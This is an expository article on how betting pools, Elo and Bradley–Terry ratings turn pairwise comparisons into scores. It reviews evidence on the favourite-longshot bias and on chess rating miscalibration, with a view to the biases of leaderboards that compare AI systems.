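# Biases of pool-relative scoring when AI systems are compared against one another

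## How betting pools and rating systems turn comparisons into scores

A pool-relative score depends on which other contestants are in the comparison. Racetrack odds are one example, because they come from how bettors divide their money among the horses in one race. Chess ratings are another, as are many rankings of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In a typical AI ranking, people or other AI systems pick the better of two answers to the same question, and a statistical procedure turns thousands of these choices into one number per system. The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for tasks like conversation or essay writing, where answers aren't simply right or wrong.

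Since the 1940s, researchers have repeatedly found a favorite-longshot bias in betting pools, in which bets on unlikely winners lose more on average than bets on likely winners. The odds therefore overstate longshots' chances. Whether rankings of AI systems contain similar systematic errors depends partly on how each scheme turns comparisons into numbers and what information is lost in the process.

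### The pari-mutuel pool

In a pari-mutuel pool, those who backed the winner share all the stakes, minus a fee, so the bets set the odds. Suppose bettors stake $600 on horse A, $300 on horse B and $100 on horse C, and the track keeps 15 percent of the $1,000. The holders of winning tickets then share $850, whichever horse wins.

| Horse | Stakes | Share of pool | Payout per dollar if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
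| A | $600 | 60% | 850 / 600 = $1.42 |
| B | $300 | 30% | 850 / 300 = $2.83 |
| C | $100 | 10% | 850 / 100 = $8.50 |

The payout includes the bettor's original dollar. Kentucky Administrative Regulations' *Calculation of payouts and distribution of pools* prescribes the same calculation in smaller steps, then requires the track to round each price down to a set break point, so real payouts are slightly lower. A 15 percent fee is realistic, since America's Best Racing's *Horse Betting Odds, Explained* puts the usual range at 15 to 22 percent. In *Odds adjustments by American horse race bettors* (1949), the psychologist Richard Griffith gave a range of 7 to 15 percent for that time.

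Economists read the pool shares as probabilities. The average return on a dollar is the horse's true chance of winning multiplied by its payout. If A really wins 60 percent of the time, a dollar on A returns 0.60 × $1.42, or 85 cents. The same calculation gives 85 cents for B at 30 percent and for C at 10 percent. When shares equal true chances, every bet has the same average loss, which is the track's fee. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, calls this condition strong efficiency and points out that it isn't guaranteed, because a horse's share of the money can differ from its chance of winning. If C's true chance were 5 percent and A's 65 percent, a dollar on C would return 42.5 cents on average and a dollar on A 92 cents.

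There is still a reason to expect the two to be close. Suppose all bettors agreed on each horse's chances and cared only about average returns. A horse with too little money on it would be the best buy and attract the next dollar, so the shares would settle at the common belief. This is why many authors call the shares "subjective probabilities". Real bettors disagree, and Brown and Lin (2012), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, prefer the more neutral "market probability". In their model, bettors arrive one at a time, each with a private estimate of the horses' chances, and bet on the horse with the largest product of estimated chance and current payout. Suppose a bettor gives A a 58 percent chance, B 30 percent and C 12 percent. At the payouts above, this bettor expects 82 cents back from a dollar on A, 85 cents from B and $1.02 from C, and so bets on C while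 believing A is almost five times as likely to win. Brown and Lin proved that the shares in this model converge to a single equilibrium, which need not equal the average of the bettors' beliefs.

Each bet also changes all the odds. If bettors put another $50 on C, C's payout falls from $8.50 to $5.95, and A's share of the pool falls from 60 to 57 percent even though the bets on A haven't changed.

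### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess organizer, developed his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which has used it since 1960; the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. An Elo rating is a number updated after each contest, such that the gap between two ratings predicts the expected result. In its now usual form the prediction is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

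where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. E is an expected score, with a win worth 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Where draws cannot occur, it is simply the probability of winning. As Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, explains, the constant 400 means that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, or 91 percent. For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, as in a worked example from the University at Buffalo. The stronger player should score about 76 percent.

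Elo started from a slightly different curve. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around an average level, with a standard deviation of 200 points. The rules that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024 still use a table to convert rating gaps to expected scores. For most purposes, the difference between the table and the formula hardly matters. The table gives 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points, the same as the formula, and 0.92 at 400 points, where the formula gives 0.91.

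After each game the player's rating changes by the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where S is the actual score and K sets how far one result can move the rating. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which applies Elo ratings to AI models, uses K = 32; FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most others and 10 for players who have reached 2400. With K = 32, a player who is 200 points ahead gains 7.7 points for a win and loses 24.3 for a defeat. If that player wins 76 percent of the games, the gains and losses cancel and the rating stays put on average. If the player wins more often than that, the gap widens until prediction and results agree.

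### The Bradley–Terry model

Elo updates ratings one game at a time, so the order of games can affect the final ratings. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing AI answers to scientific questions, gives this weakness as a reason for fitting all comparisons together. Suppose two players start at 1500 and each beats the other once. With K = 32, the first winner rises to 1516, then drops to about 1498.5 after losing the second game. That is about three points below the opponent, though their records are identical.

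The Bradley–Terry model removes this effect. It is a statistical model that fits one strength per contestant to all pairwise results at once. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. If A has strength a and B has strength b, both positive,

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

A contestant three times as strong as another wins 75 percent of their meetings. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows, by changing the base and scale, that the win-probability curve is the same as Elo's. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) converts the strengths to familiar four-digit ratings with a formula equivalent to 1500 + 400 × log10(strength).

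Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. In the basic model, these are the strengths at which every contestant's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Elo's term S − E is the difference between the actual and expected score in a single game, so each Elo update is a small step toward the Bradley–Terry solution.

Suppose that A beats B in 76 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 76 of 100, and A never meets C. The model then rates A about 3.2 times as strong as B (76/24), and B about 3.2 times as strong as C. This makes A about ten times as strong as C, so the model predicts that A would beat C 91 percent of the time. Much of the model's appeal is that it can link contestants through shared opponents. However, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a chain of comparisons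 must connect all contestants, since otherwise no overall ranking exists. A contestant who wins every comparison has no finite strength in the basic fit.

The model also assumes that one number per contestant is enough. A pool of n contestants has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the model has only n − 1 independent gaps between strengths to describe them. It cannot represent intransitivity, a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If each contestant in the cycle wins 76 percent of the time against the next, the best fit makes all three equal and predicts 50 percent for every pair.

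These formulas also apply to comparisons that aren't games. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, fits the model to visitors' votes between answers from two AI systems. It counts a vote for the first answer as 1, a vote for the second as 0 and a tie as one half. For their baseline method, Kargi and Salinas count verdicts the same way, but the verdicts come from an AI judge, a language model used in place of a person to grade or compare answers.

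### Relative and absolute scores

Both rating formulas use only the difference between two ratings. Adding a constant c to every rating changes nothing, because (R₁ + c) − (R₂ + c) = R₁ − R₂. Players rated 1700 and 1500 therefore have the same predicted result as players rated 2700 and 2500, 76 percent for the stronger player. Since the data determine only the differences, someone has to choose the overall level by convention, for instance by setting the average to 1500 or holding one contestant at a fixed value. Elo took 2000 as his reference point for strong club players because chess organizers already used it, and wrote that other numbers would have worked. Betting pools have a similar property. Doubling every stake leaves the shares and the payout per dollar bet unchanged, and because shares must add up to 100 percent, a field of champions and a field of slow horses can produce identical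 odds.

An absolute score, such as the share of tasks solved on a fixed test, does not depend on which other systems are tested. A system that solves 70 of 100 tasks scores 70 percent whether it is the only system tested or one of fifty, and if every system improves, every score can rise. Times in the mile run are also absolute scores. The record was 4:44.3 in 1865, fell by twenty seconds in nine years, and then fell by another twenty over the following seventy. Elo wrote that chess performances, by contrast, allow no absolute evaluation, because a tournament score reflects only performance against the opponents who turned up.

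Absolute scores depend on the choice of tasks, and they stop separating systems once all of them solve nearly everything. A win rate against one fixed opponent is relative to that opponent, though it may look like an absolute score. Kargi and Salinas observe that changing the opponent can change the ranking, and that a very strong or very weak opponent produces lopsided results that distinguish the candidates poorly.

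### Four errors

Miscalibration is a systematic difference between the win probabilities that scores imply and the observed results. For example, if a 200-point lead implies an expected score of 76 percent, but players with that lead average 70 percent over many thousands of games, the ratings are miscalibrated, even though they may rank everyone in the right order.

Pool dependence is a change in a contestant's score or rank caused only by others joining, leaving or being copied. Suppose A and B split 100 comparisons evenly, so their ratings are equal. If C then joins, loses to A in 76 of 100 comparisons and beats B in 76 of 100, a new Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 124 points above B. C's arrival would have made no systematic difference if the results had followed the model. Fang and colleagues describe a similar axiom behind the model's extension to choices among many options, under which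 the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is available. Adding a copy of an option can easily violate this axiom. If a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus and the company paints half its buses blue, the commuter will still drive half the time, but the axiom implies driving less often.

Selection bias is the error caused by reporting only the best of several noisy results. Elo estimated that, under the title rules of his day, a player who competed once a year needed a true level of 2450 to become an International Master, while one who competed eight times a year would probably succeed at 2370.

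Relative scores lack an absolute level, so they cannot show whether the whole pool is good, bad, improving or worsening. If every chess player gained the same amount of skill overnight, their expected results against one another, and hence their ratings, would stay the same. Ratings can also change when skill does not. Elo described how young players enter a pool with low ratings, improve, and take points from opponents whose play has not changed, so ratings in general drift downward unless the federation adds points to compensate.

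### Bettors, voters and judges

Elo opened his book with the old saying that differences of opinion cause horse races, and he thought it applied to rating systems too. Betting pools and rating systems are alike, but they differ in ways that affect which errors can carry over. A bettor risks money and responds to the odds, which, according to Whelan, track operators often update every 30 or 45 seconds. The bettor in the example above backed C because its price was good, and the bet then made that price worse. A person voting between two AI answers usually loses nothing by choosing badly and has no price to respond to. Like an AI judge, the person simply votes for the answer that seems better. Explanations of the favorite-longshot bias that rely on a taste for risky bets, or on bettors reacting to the odds, therefore need further argument before they can be applied to ratings.

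Another difference is that a race's winner doesn't depend on the betting, so anyone can compare the pool's shares with how often horses win. In a ranking built from votes, the votes are the results. Researchers can use new votes to test whether a 200-point gap corresponds to a 76 percent win rate, but not whether voters prefer the right answers.

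## Racetrack betting and the favorite-longshot bias

Griffith's 1949 study compared closing odds at American racetracks with how often horses won. He grouped horses with similar odds and found that the betting public was good at telling strong horses from weak ones. However, favorites won more often than their share of the pool implied, and longshots less often. As Whelan notes, no group made money for its backers, but people who bet on longshots lost more.

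### The size of the bias

The largest study of this bias is Snowberg and Wolfers's *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010). Its data cover all 6.4 million starts in American races from 1992 to 2001, where a start is one horse running in one race. Dropping races with problematic records left about 5.6 million starts from 678,729 races. Odds of 100/1 mean a profit of $100 on a winning $1 bet.

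| Bet | Average return on a dollar |
|---|---|
| The favorite in every race | 94.5 cents |
| Horses at odds from 4/1 to 9/1 | about 82 cents |
| Horses picked at random | 77 cents |
| Horses at 100/1 or longer | about 39 cents |

Betting on horses at random loses more than the track's usual fee of 15 to 22 percent, because a random bettor puts as much on a 100/1 outsider as on the favorite, while the public puts most of its money on horses with a real chance.

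A small error in probability causes the large loss on extreme longshots. If a horse at exactly 100/1 returns an average of 39 cents on the dollar, it wins about one race in 259. With a fee of 18 percent, its share of the pool is about 1 in 123, which implies a 0.8 percent chance of winning when the true chance is 0.4 percent. An error of less than half a percentage point would hardly matter for a favorite, but here it costs bettors half their expected return.

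Snowberg and Wolfers found the same pattern in 2.7 million Australian and 380,000 British starts, and the American curve has barely changed since Griffith's study. They did not confirm two other well-known claims. Bets on extreme favorites lost money in all of their datasets, although earlier authors had reported a profit. In the large dataset, returns in the last race of the day did not differ significantly from those in other races, although some small studies had found that bettors chase their losses in the last race by backing longer odds.

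### Love of risk or misjudged chances

One explanation is that bettors like risk. The economist Richard Quandt made this argument in 1986, and Whelan restates it as follows. Bettors know that they lose money on average, so they must enjoy the gamble. Given two bets with the same average return, they prefer the one with the rarer and larger prize. But they can't all back the longshot, because a tiny bet on any other horse would then take nearly the whole pool if that horse won. The odds settle only when all the bets are equally attractive. For bettors who like risk, this means that the favorite must offer a higher average return to make up for its lower risk.

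The theory that bettors love risk fits the steep losses at long odds, since the spread of possible outcomes grows very quickly as the chance of winning shrinks. But Whelan finds it hard to believe. People who bet on horses also buy insurance, and they don't spend their evenings betting on coin tosses with friends, though risk-lovers would enjoy that. It would also be odd for someone to make a bet for the thrill while knowing that it loses more than half its value on average.

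The other explanation, which goes back to Griffith, is that bettors misjudge small probabilities. Psychologists have found that people distinguish poorly between small and tiny chances and undervalue outcomes that are very likely but not certain. Snowberg and Wolfers found that a standard curve from this research, with one adjustable parameter, fits the racetrack data closely. With their value for that parameter, bettors treat a 1 percent chance as if it were 1.6 percent, and an 80 percent chance as if it were 78 percent.

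Average returns on single horses cannot distinguish these explanations. Ignoring the fee, suppose a horse at 100/1 wins one race in 200. A risk-lover who knows this will bet if winning $100 feels 200 times as good as keeping the dollar, counting a lost dollar as zero. A risk-neutral bettor will make the same bet after mistaking a 1 in 200 chance for 1 in 101. Either a taste for risk or a pattern of misjudgment alone can fit any set of odds and results exactly.

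Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to bets on combinations of horses. The bettor picks the first two finishers in order for an exacta, the first two in either order for a quinella, and the first three in order for a trifecta. If bettors misjudge chances one step at a time, the prices of these bets should follow from the prices of bets on single horses. If bettors love risk, an exacta should carry an extra premium, because it is much riskier than a bet on either horse alone.

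If horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1, then, leaving out the fee, bettors act as if A has one chance in five of winning and B has one in ten. Bets on single horses in this range all return about the same, so bettors misjudge neither horse relative to the other. If A wins, B competes with the rest of the field for second place, and a standard formula gives it a chance of 0.1/(1 − 0.2), or one in eight. A bettor who judges the two steps in turn will treat the exacta of A then B as a 1-in-40 chance (1/5 × 1/8), which corresponds to odds of 39/1. The same steps give 44/1 for B then A and about 20/1 for the quinella. These match the average odds that bettors set.

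From the odds on single horses, Snowberg and Wolfers calculated that a risk-loving bettor would accept 39/1 on an event that happens only once in 54 tries. If love of risk set the prices, an exacta at 39/1 would therefore win about once in 54 tries.

The misjudgment model predicted prices better across all the combination bets. The table shows each model's average error as a percentage of the actual price, and how often the misjudgment model came closer.

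| Bet | Number of bets | Error, love of risk | Error, misjudgment | Misjudgment closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The results were similar when Snowberg and Wolfers estimated the chances of finishing second from past races instead of using the formula. They also tested both models on 60,288 races, taking the first two finishers as given and using the exacta and quinella prices to predict which of the two had won. The misjudgment model's predictions tracked the actual results. The risk-love model usually gave the actual winner less than an even chance because, under that model, the price of the winning exacta includes a large premium.

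This is good evidence against love of risk as the main cause. It is weaker evidence for misjudgment, since the better model still missed exacta prices by 28 percent on average, and neither model fit well at long odds. The test also supports only one form of misjudgment, in which bettors judge each step separately. Bettors who misjudged the combined chance directly would produce the same prices as risk-lovers. Some independent support comes from online poker, where Vaughan Williams, Sung and colleagues (2016) found the same bias and misjudgment explained it better than love of risk.

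### Late bets by informed bettors

The bias can also arise when every bettor reasons correctly. *Late Informed Betting and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2003) models bettors who each know something the others don't. An early bet would reveal that knowledge through the odds, and others could copy it. Informed bettors therefore wait until the last minute and bet without seeing one another's bets.

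A small example shows why this distorts the odds. Suppose the public thinks two horses have equal chances. Ten bettors each receive a private tip that is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, and each puts a dollar on the tipped horse. Six bet on A and four on B, so A's share of the pool is 60 percent. Four of the tips for A cancel out the four for B, leaving two in A's favor. Each of these multiplies the odds that A wins by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds become 2.25 to one and A's chance is 69 percent. The pool therefore understates the favorite's chance and overstates the longshot's, since B has 40 percent of the pool but only a 31 percent chance of winning. The error would shrink if the bettors could see the final split and bet again, because they would put more on A, but the race has started by then.

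The gap widens with more bettors. If 100 bettors split 55 to 45, ten tips are left over, and A's true chance is 98 percent. The actual effect is much smaller because real tips overlap: bettors talk to the same stable hands and read the same newspapers. With very few bettors, the error reverses. A split of three to one gives A a 75 percent share, but its chance is again only 69 percent. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010) shows more generally that the direction and size of the bias depend on how much private information there is relative to noise.

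Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, tested this account on twenty years of Japanese races, for which the racing association publishes the odds about every five minutes. Bettors place nearly half of their money in the last five minutes. Among horses with the same final odds, those whose odds fell in the last five minutes returned more on average than those whose odds rose, which suggests that the final odds do not contain everything that bettors know. Movements earlier in the half hour before the race made no such difference. Accounting for the late movements made the link between final odds and returns much weaker.

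This would be expected if informed bettors bet late and the odds don't fully reflect their bets. However, late bets do not explain the whole bias. When Hanyu and colleagues used only the odds available five minutes before the race, longshots still returned less than favorites, so they allowed that bettors' tastes and misjudgments may also contribute.

### Disagreement and random bets

In 1977 the economist Mukhtar Ali showed that disagreement among bettors is enough to produce the bias. The bettors in his model have no inside information and no taste for risk, and the typical bettor is right about each horse's chances.

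Whelan turns the idea into a simple model. Suppose two horses race, the track charges no fee, and the favorite's true chance of winning is 75 percent. The bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly from 50 to 100 percent, so they are correct on average. Each bettor puts a dollar on whichever horse looks underpriced. If the favorite's share of the pool is s, the favorite looks underpriced to everyone whose estimate is above s, and the longshot looks underpriced to everyone else.

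The share cannot settle at the true 75 percent. At that price, half of the bettors would think the favorite too expensive and back the longshot, which would push the share down to 50 percent. But at 50 percent, nobody would back the longshot. The share settles where it equals the proportion of bettors whose estimates are higher:

s = (1 − s) / 0.5, which gives s = 2/3.

The favorite then pays $1.50 per dollar and the longshot $3. If their true chances of winning are 75 and 25 percent, a dollar bet returns an average of $1.125 on the favorite and $0.75 on the longshot. Both groups of bettors read the odds correctly, but the people who bet on the longshot are those who overestimated its chance of winning.

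The more bettors disagree, the larger the bias. If the estimates run only from 70 to 80 percent, the favorite returns $1.03 and the longshot 92 cents. Even with this narrow spread of five points either way, the bias becomes severe at the extremes, where a horse with a 5 percent chance returns 55 cents and its opponent returns about $1.05. This resembles the racetrack data, in which losses rise slowly at first and then steeply. Whelan prefers this explanation because it doesn't require irrational bettors, but it assumes that bettors stick to their own estimates after seeing that the odds differ from them, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem.

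The combination bets are also a problem for this theory. Snowberg and Wolfers argue that a disagreement model makes the same predictions as love of risk if bettors judge an exacta as a single gamble. In that case, the evidence from these bets against love of risk also counts against the disagreement model.

Random betting would have a similar effect. Some people pick a horse for its name or its jockey's colors, and these bets spread evenly over the field. Suppose the favorite in a two-horse race has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 20 percent of the money is random while the rest follows the true chances. The favorite's share is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82 percent. With a 15 percent fee, a dollar bet on the favorite returns 93 cents on average, and a dollar bet on the longshot returns 47 cents. Even the better bet loses money, so nobody can profit by correcting the odds. William Hurley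 and Lawrence McDonough proposed an explanation of this kind in 1995.

### Pools without the bias

Not every pool shows the bias. Busche and Hall (1988), in *An Exception to the Risk Preference Anomaly*, used the usual methods and found that Hong Kong bettors seemed risk-neutral or risk-averse. Busche later found no bias in another 2,690 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan. The Japanese result now looks doubtful, because Hanyu and colleagues found a clear bias in a much larger dataset. The Hong Kong result has held up better. Schnytzer and Luppi, in *Painful Regret and Elation at the Track*, also found no bias there, although bettors showed loss aversion, feeling losses more strongly than equal gains. They took this as a hint that the bias elsewhere may come from differences in information rather than psychology.

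Busche and Hall pointed out that much more money was bet per race in Hong Kong than in the North American studies. Large pools might attract professionals whose bets correct the odds, but this is a guess about one city, and high volume alone does not remove the bias in other markets.

Gandar, Zuber and Johnson (2001), in *Searching for the favourite-longshot bias down under*, found that people in New Zealand who bet early and away from the track favored longshots, and that late bettors removed much of the resulting error. The bias was mostly gone by the close of betting. Late bettors therefore seem well informed in both New Zealand and Japan, but they corrected the odds more fully in New Zealand.

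Some pools show a reverse bias, in which favorites are the worse bet. *Bookmaker and Pari-Mutuel Betting* traces part of this to the steps in which pools quote their odds. Rounding down takes a larger share of a favorite's payout. Five cents off $1.25 costs the favorite's backers 4 percent, while five cents off $50 costs the longshot's backers 0.1 percent. According to the paper, the steps that bookmakers use have the opposite effect, which may help explain why the favorite-longshot bias is usually stronger with bookmakers than in pools.

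### Bookmakers

A bookmaker offers fixed odds, so the payout doesn't depend on later bets. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2023) showed that the bias also appears in fixed-odds betting. In 56,004 professional tennis matches from 2011 to 2022, bettors lost more the less likely their player was to win.

The explanations for pools don't apply directly to bookmakers' odds. Suppose the favorite in a two-player match has an 80 percent chance of winning, and bookmakers need 5 percent of each bet for costs and profit. They will offer a payout of $1.19 per dollar on the favorite (0.95/0.8) and $4.75 on the longshot (0.95/0.2), so that each bet returns 95 cents on average. Some customers might like longshots enough to accept $4, but a bookmaker who offered only $4 would lose them to a competitor offering $4.75. Competition therefore prevents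 bettors' tastes and mistakes from affecting the odds.

Whelan's answer is that bookmakers dislike risk. If customers' estimates of the favorite's chance are spread evenly from 70 to 90 percent, 29 percent of them will back the favorite at these odds, 44 percent will back the longshot, and the rest won't bet. If 100 potential customers have a dollar each, the bookmaker takes in $73 and pays out about $34 if the favorite wins or $209 if the longshot does. To limit losses when longshots win, a cautious bookmaker offers less on longshots and more on favorites. A bookmaker who took this caution to its limit would set odds in proportion to the bets, which recreates a pool and the bias that Ali described.

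According to an older theory, bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots because they fear insiders who know the result. *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2025) tested this in a model where ordinary bettors are right on average. Adding a few insiders barely changed the odds on longshots relative to favorites.

Bettors may learn to avoid longshots. Feess, Mueller and Schumacher (2014), in *The favorite-longshot bias, bet sizes, and the impact of experience*, followed individual customers in New Zealand's fixed-odds market and found that experienced bettors backed favorites more often and earned better returns. Misjudgment explains this better than a stable taste for risk does, although bettors who lose heavily may also quit before they become experienced.

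### Prediction markets

On the American exchange Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Kalshi has no pool or bookmaker, so one trader, the maker, offers a price, and another, the taker, accepts it. A contract that costs 5 cents implies a chance of about 5 percent. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. The prices were good forecasts overall, but people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money. Those who bought contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

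Takers lost an average of 31.5 percent per contract, and makers lost 9.6 percent. Both averages can be negative, even though before fees one side's loss is the other's gain, because a 5-cent contract counts as much as a 95-cent one. If an event priced at 5 cents happens 3 percent of the time, the buyer loses 40 percent on average, while the trader who paid 95 cents for the other side gains only about 2 percent.

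Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree and choose whether to make offers or accept them. The traders with the most extreme opinions accept offers, which explains why takers do worse. Disagreement alone did not explain why both groups lost money on longshots, so the model also assumes that traders slightly overestimate small chances. Higher trading volume did not remove the bias, which makes it less likely that Hong Kong's large pools alone explain its absence there. The bias was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024.

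*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026), a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, instead describes the error as betting too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". This overlaps with the favorite-longshot bias, because unlikely events mostly end in "no". But if traders generally favored "yes", those contracts would also lose money at 50 cents. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to "yes" contracts implies a loss of 1.6 cents at a price of 5 cents, no loss at 50 and a gain of 1.5 cents at 95, which fits a favorite-longshot bias better.

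The evidence from Polymarket, a larger exchange, is more mixed. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. The loss on longshots shrank to 6.3 cents when every contract counted equally. Grouping contracts by event first, such as all the candidates in one election, turned the loss into a gain of 4.1 cents. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency markets but absent in sports, where researchers first found it.

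The bias can also change direction within the life of a single market. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) found longshots slightly overpriced well before the day being bet on, but favorites heavily overpriced in the last 1 to 12 hours. The data cover only one month of temperature bets in ten cities.

### What each explanation requires

The explanations make different demands on a market, so they would carry over to different kinds of rankings.

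| Explanation | Something at stake | Prices to respond to | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love of risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misjudged chances | No | Only if people bet instead of stating probabilities | No |
| Late informed bets | Only as a reason to wait | No, since the final odds are unknown | Yes |
| Disagreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random bets | No | No | No |
| Cautious bookmakers | Yes, for the bookmaker | Yes, set by the bookmaker | No |

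The disagreement theory depends on prices more than the other explanations do. In the example with estimates from 50 to 100 percent, suppose the same people vote for the likelier winner instead of betting. Nobody thinks the favorite has less than an even chance, so it gets practically every vote. The betting pool put the favorite's share below its true chance of 75 percent, but without prices, the vote puts it far above.

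In the late-betting theory, the money at stake explains why informed bettors wait, but the gap between a 60 percent share and a 69 percent chance comes from counting independent tips. The same gap could appear in an unpaid vote if someone read the vote share as the probability of a separate outcome, such as a particular horse winning.

Random choices bias a vote even when no money or prices are involved. A voter who picks without looking pulls the result toward an even split, as a random bettor does, so the stronger contestant looks weaker than it would if every voter chose carefully.

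## Chess and Codeforces ratings tested against results

Elo ratings share the racetrack's bias if favorites score more than the formula predicts, and have the opposite bias if they score less. Chess players have used Elo ratings the longest. FIDE once received only each player's tournament total, but since rule changes in 2006 and 2008 it has collected the result of every rated game.

### How far favorites fall short

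The statistician Jeff Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared expected and actual scores in 1.54 million chess games from October 2007 to August 2010. FIDE later asked Sonas to check newer games, and *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports the results.

| Favorite's lead | Games | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 points | 2007–2010 | 73% | 70% |
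| 240 points | 2007–2010 | 80% | 76% |
| 400 points | 2007–2010 | 92% | 88% |
| 200 points | Five years to 2023 | 76% | 68% |
| 500 points | Last few years to 2023 | 96% | 85% |

In the older games, players with a 240-point lead scored as if they were 200 points ahead, and those with a 180-point lead as if they were 150 ahead. Multiplying every gap by five-sixths made the formula fit well. The distortion had grown by 2023, when players rated 1000 and 2000 performed as if they were barely 600 points apart. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, had to correct for this drift when fitting a model to 7.67 million games, and multiplied rating gaps for players below 2000 by about 0.67 in January 2016 and 0.57 in April 2023.

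Other data show a smaller shortfall. *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2018), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, cites a survey by the statistician Mark Glickman in which players with a 200-point lead scored about 72 percent. In the 2.1 million games Berg analyzed, all between players rated above 2000, underdogs also did better than the formula predicted, but the effect was small compared with the advantage of playing White, which was worth about 35 points.

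The error matters to players who choose their tournaments. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) considers a player rated 1950 with K = 20. Playing at their usual level, the player would lose about 12 points in ten games against opponents around 200 points weaker, and gain about 9 in ten games against opponents around 200 points stronger.

At very large rating gaps, a FIDE rule can reverse the direction of the error. The rule counts a lead of more than 400 points as 400, so the expected score never exceeds 92 percent. FIDE introduced an earlier version of this cap to encourage grandmasters to enter open tournaments. In the 2007–2010 games, players who led by 700 points or more typically scored at least 98 percent, so the capped prediction was too low. In October 2025 FIDE ended the cap for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point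 rule*, Sonas thought that a cap of 96 or 98 percent would have matched results better. Without the cap, these players' expected score against very weak opponents is close to 100 percent, but even a grandmaster sometimes gives up a draw.

### Noise makes ratings overstate favorites

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of games. Suppose one player is rated 400 points above another, which gives an expected score of 0.909. If the true gap is equally likely to be 250 or 550 points, the expected score is either 0.808 or 0.960, and the average is 0.884. The average is below 0.909 because the curve flattens as it approaches 1. A gap 150 points smaller lowers the favorite's expected score by ten percentage points, while a gap 150 points larger raises it by only five. A bell curve of possible gaps, centered on 400 with a standard deviation of 150, gives almost the same average, 0.88. Between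 players with equal ratings, the errors cancel and the expected score remains one half.

This amount of noise nearly explains the older games. It would lower the expected scores for leads of 180, 240 and 400 points to about 71, 77 and 88 percent, and Sonas found 70, 76 and 88. It cannot explain the newer games, because lowering the score for a 200-point lead from 76 to 68 percent would take an error in the gap with a standard deviation of about 320 points, or roughly 225 for each player. Elo assumed that a player's form varies by only 200 points from game to game, and a rating based on dozens of games should be much more accurate than a single performance.

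*Do You Want to Know a Secret?* goes too far in arguing that every simple prediction curve of this shape must be overconfident. A flatter curve that already allowed for typical noise could be right on average. But flattening FIDE's table would not fix the problem for long, because favorites would beat the new, lower expectations and gain points, which would widen the rating gaps again. Sonas rejected a new table for this reason.

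Noise also tends to exaggerate rating gaps, because players near the top of a list are there partly through strength and partly through lucky recent results, while some near the bottom were unlucky. Suppose true strengths have a standard deviation of 300 points and the error in each rating has one of 100. The variances are 90,000 and 10,000, so 90 percent of the variation in ratings is real, and a 400-point gap on the list corresponds to a true gap of 360 points on average. Given the remaining uncertainty about that gap, the favorite's expected score is about 87 percent.

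Glickman designed a rating system, Glicko, that stores an uncertainty with each rating and makes more cautious predictions when that uncertainty is large. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000), he wrote that Elo's fundamental weakness is that it doesn't distinguish more certain ratings from less certain ones.

### Shrinkage makes ratings understate favorites

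Statisticians often deal with noise by shrinkage, which pulls all estimates toward the average. One way is to add imaginary draws. Suppose A wins 10 of 11 games against B, which gives odds of ten to one. The basic fit then puts A 400 points ahead. With two imaginary draws, A has 11 points from 13 games. The odds fall to 5.5 to one and the gap to 296 points, which predicts a score of 85 percent. If A is in fact 400 points stronger, A will keep scoring 91 percent and beat the prediction. The effect fades with more games. After 100 wins in 110 games, two imaginary draws reduce the gap only to 385 points.

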